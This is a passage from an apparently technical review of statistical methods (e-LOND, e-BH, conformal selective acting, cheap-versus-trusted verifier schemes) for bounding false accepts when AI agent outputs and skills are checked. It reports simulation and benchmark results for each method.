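With p-values, r-LOND allows any dependence between tests by dividing the level of the t-th test by a factor that is typically 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/t, or about 7.5 at the 1,000th test. With e-values, e-LOND allows any dependence without this reduction. In Xu and Ramdas's simulations, e-LOND made more discoveries than r-LOND, and also more than LORD* when many of the tests depended on one another.

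The proof for e-LOND is short. Let R be the total number of discoveries at the end.

1. A false discovery at test t adds 1/R to the false discovery proportion. Its e-value E<sub>t</sub> is at least 1/α<sub>t</sub>, so 1/R is at most α<sub>t</sub>E<sub>t</sub>/R.
2. Since test t is itself a discovery, R is at least R<sub>t−1</sub> + 1. Substituting the formula for α<sub>t</sub> shows that the contribution is at most αγ<sub>t</sub>E<sub>t</sub>.
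3. The expected value of E<sub>t</sub> is at most 1 for a true null, so the expected contribution is at most αγ<sub>t</sub>. Over all tests these add up to at most α.

Expected values add up whether or not the tests are independent, so the proof works for any dependence. The same steps also limit the FDR of all accepted outputs to α with retries, if the level α<sub>t</sub> of each task t is divided among its candidates in fractions that add up to at most 1.

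Even when the loop stops each test early, each null must hold given the full history at the start of that test, as Chettupalli and Dingari point out, who use e-LOND in their registry of agent skills. Checks on new tasks may share a model or provider, but a reused test suite or a judge with a blind spot can make the e-values invalid. When several tests run at once, the count of earlier discoveries should include only those known when a new test starts.

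### What each guarantee costs

A user with many tasks can limit the probability of a false accept in each run, the false discovery rate (FDR), or the probability of any false accept across all tasks. The table compares these options at the 1,000th task in the running example, with one candidate per task and 300 earlier accepts. The last two rows use a slowly falling schedule that Chettupalli and Dingari describe, with shares proportional to 1/((t + 1) log²(t + 1)).

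| What stays at or below 5% | Level for the 1,000th task | Score needed | Average checks for a correct candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a false accept in each run | 5% | 20 | about 3 |
| FDR | 0.015% | 6,700 | about 8 |
| Chance of any false accept across all tasks | 0.00005% | 2 million | about 13 |

The limit per run requires the fewest checks, but it allows up to 50 wrong outputs in 1,000 runs, no matter how few correct ones are accepted. FDR control requires about five more checks here. Without the 300 earlier accepts, it would require as many checks as ruling out any false accept, because there would be no evidence that the stream contains feasible tasks.

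FDR control suits work in which each wrong output causes a moderate loss, such as a patch that a reviewer can later revert. If one wrong output could do serious damage, a low average share of wrong outputs is not enough protection, and the five extra checks for the strictest guarantee are little work by comparison. Wrong candidates mostly fail early under all three rules, so the extra checks are mostly run on correct ones.

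### Why stopping at 1/α defeats e-BH

Once all the results are available, a user can control the FDR at level α with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, the standard method for p-values. Its e-value version, *e-BH*, finds the largest k for which at least k of the m e-values reach m/(kα), then rejects the nulls with the k highest e-values.

One procedure stops checking each candidate once its score reaches 1/α, then applies e-BH to the whole batch. Suppose a batch has 100 tasks, half with a correct candidate, and the loop stops each likelihood-ratio test once the score reaches 20 (α = 0.05). About 40 of the correct candidates stop after two passes, with a score of 20.25. The others stop at higher scores, but below 90, because their scores were below 20 before the last pass and one pass multiplies the score by 4.5.

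The e-BH procedure accepts none of the 100 candidates, even though all 50 correct ones reached a score of 20. Accepting 50 candidates would require 50 scores of at least 40, and accepting ten would require ten scores of at least 200. The scores also fall short for every other number of acceptances. Scores of 20.25 would be enough only if 99 of the candidates had them.

Chettupalli and Dingari prove a general version for betting tests that stop at 1/α. With the bets they consider, e-BH accepts nothing until between 67% and 80% of the batch reaches the threshold. For a test of whether a skill helps at all, no valid bet can lower that share below half.

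The user can fix this by stopping at a score of m/α instead. In the example, that score is 2,000, and reaching it takes about seven checks per correct candidate instead of three. Running every test to its maximum length also works but loses the savings from early stopping. e-LOND avoids the problem because it sets the required score before each test starts.

### Few skills pass under online control

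To see how much these rules matter on real data, Chettupalli and Dingari reanalysed SkillsBench, the benchmark that compares agents with and without skills. It has 87 skills, each with 18 paired results from different combinations of model and harness. They applied several rules at the 5% level:

| Rule | Skills admitted out of 87 |
|---|---|
| Separate t-test for each skill | 27 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg on all the t-tests | 21 |
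| Separate betting test for each skill | 17 |
| e-BH on the final betting scores | 10 |
| e-LOND, skills in random order of arrival | 2.4 on average |
| Betting test with equal shares of the error budget | 2 |

e-LOND admitted between zero and five skills in 90% of the random orders. Most of the drop from 17 is due to the low level. Under the slowly falling schedule, for example, the 40th skill would need a score of about 8,000 if the registry had admitted two skills before it. Few skills can reach that score with only 18 results.

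Most of the skills that e-LOND leaves out are probably helpful. When each of the 18 results was repeatedly split into random halves, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure admitted an average of 14.8 skills based on one half. In the other half, these skills raised the pass rate by an average of 57 percentage points, and 99% of them had a positive effect. A one-off analysis of a finished benchmark can therefore identify many good skills, but its guarantee doesn't cover a registry where skills are accepted or rejected as they arrive and exams are stopped early.

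More data would close much of the gap. The median helpful skill needs an estimated 56 task variants if tested separately and 135 with FDR control across the library. SWE-Skills-Bench has only ten paired results for each combination of skill and configuration, and even the separate betting tests admitted none of its 392 combinations. The highest score was 7.6, below the 20 needed for admission.

### Certifying a threshold from later outcomes

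The procedures so far don't use feedback on whether accepted outputs were correct. In many deployments this feedback becomes available later, for example when a reviewer inspects the work, and a system can use it to adjust its threshold.

Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, consider an organisation that runs its own specialised model and keeps training it. The model attaches a confidence score to each output, and the system releases outputs that meet a threshold. The method chooses among 15 thresholds:

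1. For each threshold, it keeps a running evidence score against the null "at least a share α of the outputs that meet this threshold are wrong".
2. After each output, a trusted check reveals the truth. For every threshold the output met, a correct output multiplies the evidence by 1 + λα and a wrong one by 1 − λ(1 − α), where λ is the bet.
3. Once the evidence for a threshold is high enough, the method certifies it. The system uses the most permissive certified threshold, and releases nothing until there is one.

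With high probability, the share of released outputs that are wrong stays below α plus an allowance at every moment. The allowance shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of releases. Unlike FDR control, which bounds an average over streams, this guarantee applies to the actual stream. The guarantee requires that a more permissive threshold never be safer than a stricter one, and that safe thresholds stay safe for a known period. A retry loop could break the second condition, because its late attempts come mostly from hard tasks.

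Certification is slow when α is small. At α = 5%, with the paper's bet and no head start, certifying the first threshold would take roughly 2,000 correct outputs in a row. Khosravi and Huo use labelled data to provide a head start.

The method had no violations of its error limit in 480 simulated streams from eight benchmarks. At the main setting for each benchmark, it released 53% of outputs on average. It also had no violations in 100 runs from five live experiments, which used four base models and continued training between rounds. However, the simulated streams repeat the same questions up to 30 times, and violations are counted only after 500 releases. In a maths run with a 40% limit, the share of released outputs that were wrong reached 57.7% after that point, but this did not count as a violation because it was within the allowance above the limit.

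The method needs the true outcome of every output, including those it withholds. If the organisation checks only released outputs, it gains no evidence about more permissive thresholds, and a system with no certified threshold stays stuck. A random sample of all outputs avoids this. The method gives each sampled result more weight, so the guarantee still holds but certification takes longer. Khosravi and Huo tested this on maths problems with a 40% limit:

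| Outputs checked | Rounds until first certification | Outputs released | Runs that exceeded the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70 | 93% | 1 of 20 |
| 50% | 138 | 86% | 3 of 20 |
| 20% | 312 | 71% | 6 of 20 |
| 10% | 705 | 47% | 6 of 20 |

At the study's usual settings, the theorem allows up to 20% of runs to exceed their bound, so six of 20 runs doing so could be due to chance. Twenty runs are too few to show that sparse checking is as safe in practice as full checking.

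### Combining cheap and trusted checks

*When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can send a response to a trusted verifier before deciding whether to accept it. Another verifier, which uses fewer resources, first scores each response. The system accepts responses with high scores, rejects those with low scores and sends those in between to the trusted verifier, along with a small random share of the high- and low-scoring responses. Without these random checks, the system could start accepting nearly everything without detecting that much of it was wrong.

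Each trusted result adjusts two thresholds. The accept threshold rises if a wrong response scored above it and falls by a smaller amount if a wrong response scored below it. These adjustments balance when a share α of wrong responses would score above the threshold. The second threshold limits the rejection of correct responses in the same way.

The guarantee makes no assumptions about the stream, so it holds even if the agent adapts to earlier verdicts. But it limits only the false-pass rate, the share of wrong responses that the system accepts, so many of the accepted responses could still be wrong. Suppose 10% of responses are correct, the system accepts them all, and α is 15%. Wrong responses that the system accepts could then make up 13.5% of all responses and 57% of accepted ones.

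The limit also includes an allowance that grows as trusted checks become rarer. With 95% confidence, a step size of 0.05 and random checks on 10% of high and low scores, the paper's formula gives an allowance of 35 percentage points after 1,000 wrong responses. The allowance falls to five points after about 37,000 wrong responses.

In the experiments, the error rates settled near their 15% targets much sooner than the formula guarantees. On Sudoku puzzles, sending every step to the trusted verifier solved 44.2% of puzzles with 5.32 trusted checks each. The adaptive method solved 43.1% with 2.87 checks, or 46% fewer, while the less trusted verifier alone solved 33.6%. The reduction was smaller on the hardest maths problems, where the model kept generating answers until the system accepted one or the attempts ran out. There the adaptive method solved 60% with two trusted checks per problem,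 compared with 63.5% and 2.8 checks when the trusted verifier checked everything.

The cheap verifier may become less reliable as the tasks change. The method in *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (Hajihashemi and Shen, 2026) therefore keeps several cheap verifiers with separate thresholds and learns which one to use. It also considers how many of the model's other answers agree with the current one. With a 20% target on four datasets, it accepted 14% to 20% of wrong responses and used the trusted verifier in 15% to 25% of rounds. The earlier method, with either cheap verifier alone, accepted 26% to 84% of wrong responses.

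The new method also uses agreement between answers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of choosing between verifiers. Agreement may matter a lot on the MATH benchmark, where the cheap verifiers gave even wrong answers an average score of about 0.83. The trusted verifier for two of the datasets was a language model, GPT-4o, so the results would not show errors it shares with the cheap verifiers.

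The earlier method missed the target, but this is consistent with its theorem, which allows error above the target. The allowance is large for short streams, and these had at most 3,000 responses each. Under the settings used above, the allowance would be about 53 percentage points after 500 wrong responses, so a 20% target would guarantee only that the system accepts no more than 73% of wrong responses.
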